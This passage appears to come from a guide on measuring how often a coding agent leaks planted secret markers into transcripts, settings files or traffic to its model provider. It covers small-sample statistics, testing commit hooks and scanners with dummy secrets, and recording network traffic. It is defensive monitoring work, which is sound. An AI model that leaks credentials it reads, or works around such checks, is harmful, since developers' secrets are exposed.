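One session without a leak is weak evidence that the leak rate is low. If no marker leaks in 20 sessions, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. After 60 sessions without a leak, that limit falls to about 5%. Comparisons also need many sessions. If the marker reaches the transcript in 6 of 20 sessions, and in 1 of 20 after the developer adds a wrapper script like `check-db`, the script probably helped. But a difference at least this large would occur about 9% of the time even if the script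 had no effect.

The developer should count each destination separately because the remedies differ. A marker in the transcript means the agent read or printed the value, and one in the settings file means somebody also approved a command containing it. The developer can also use markers to test the scanners. In a throwaway private repository, they can write one marker as an ordinary password after `PGPASSWORD=`, add a revoked token with a known prefix, and check whether the commit hook and the server stop each one.

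Searching files misses secrets that were sent only to the model's provider. To count those leaks, the developer has to record the agent's network traffic, as Roleke did in his experiment with planted secrets. He published the code and data, which another developer could adapt to a current agent.
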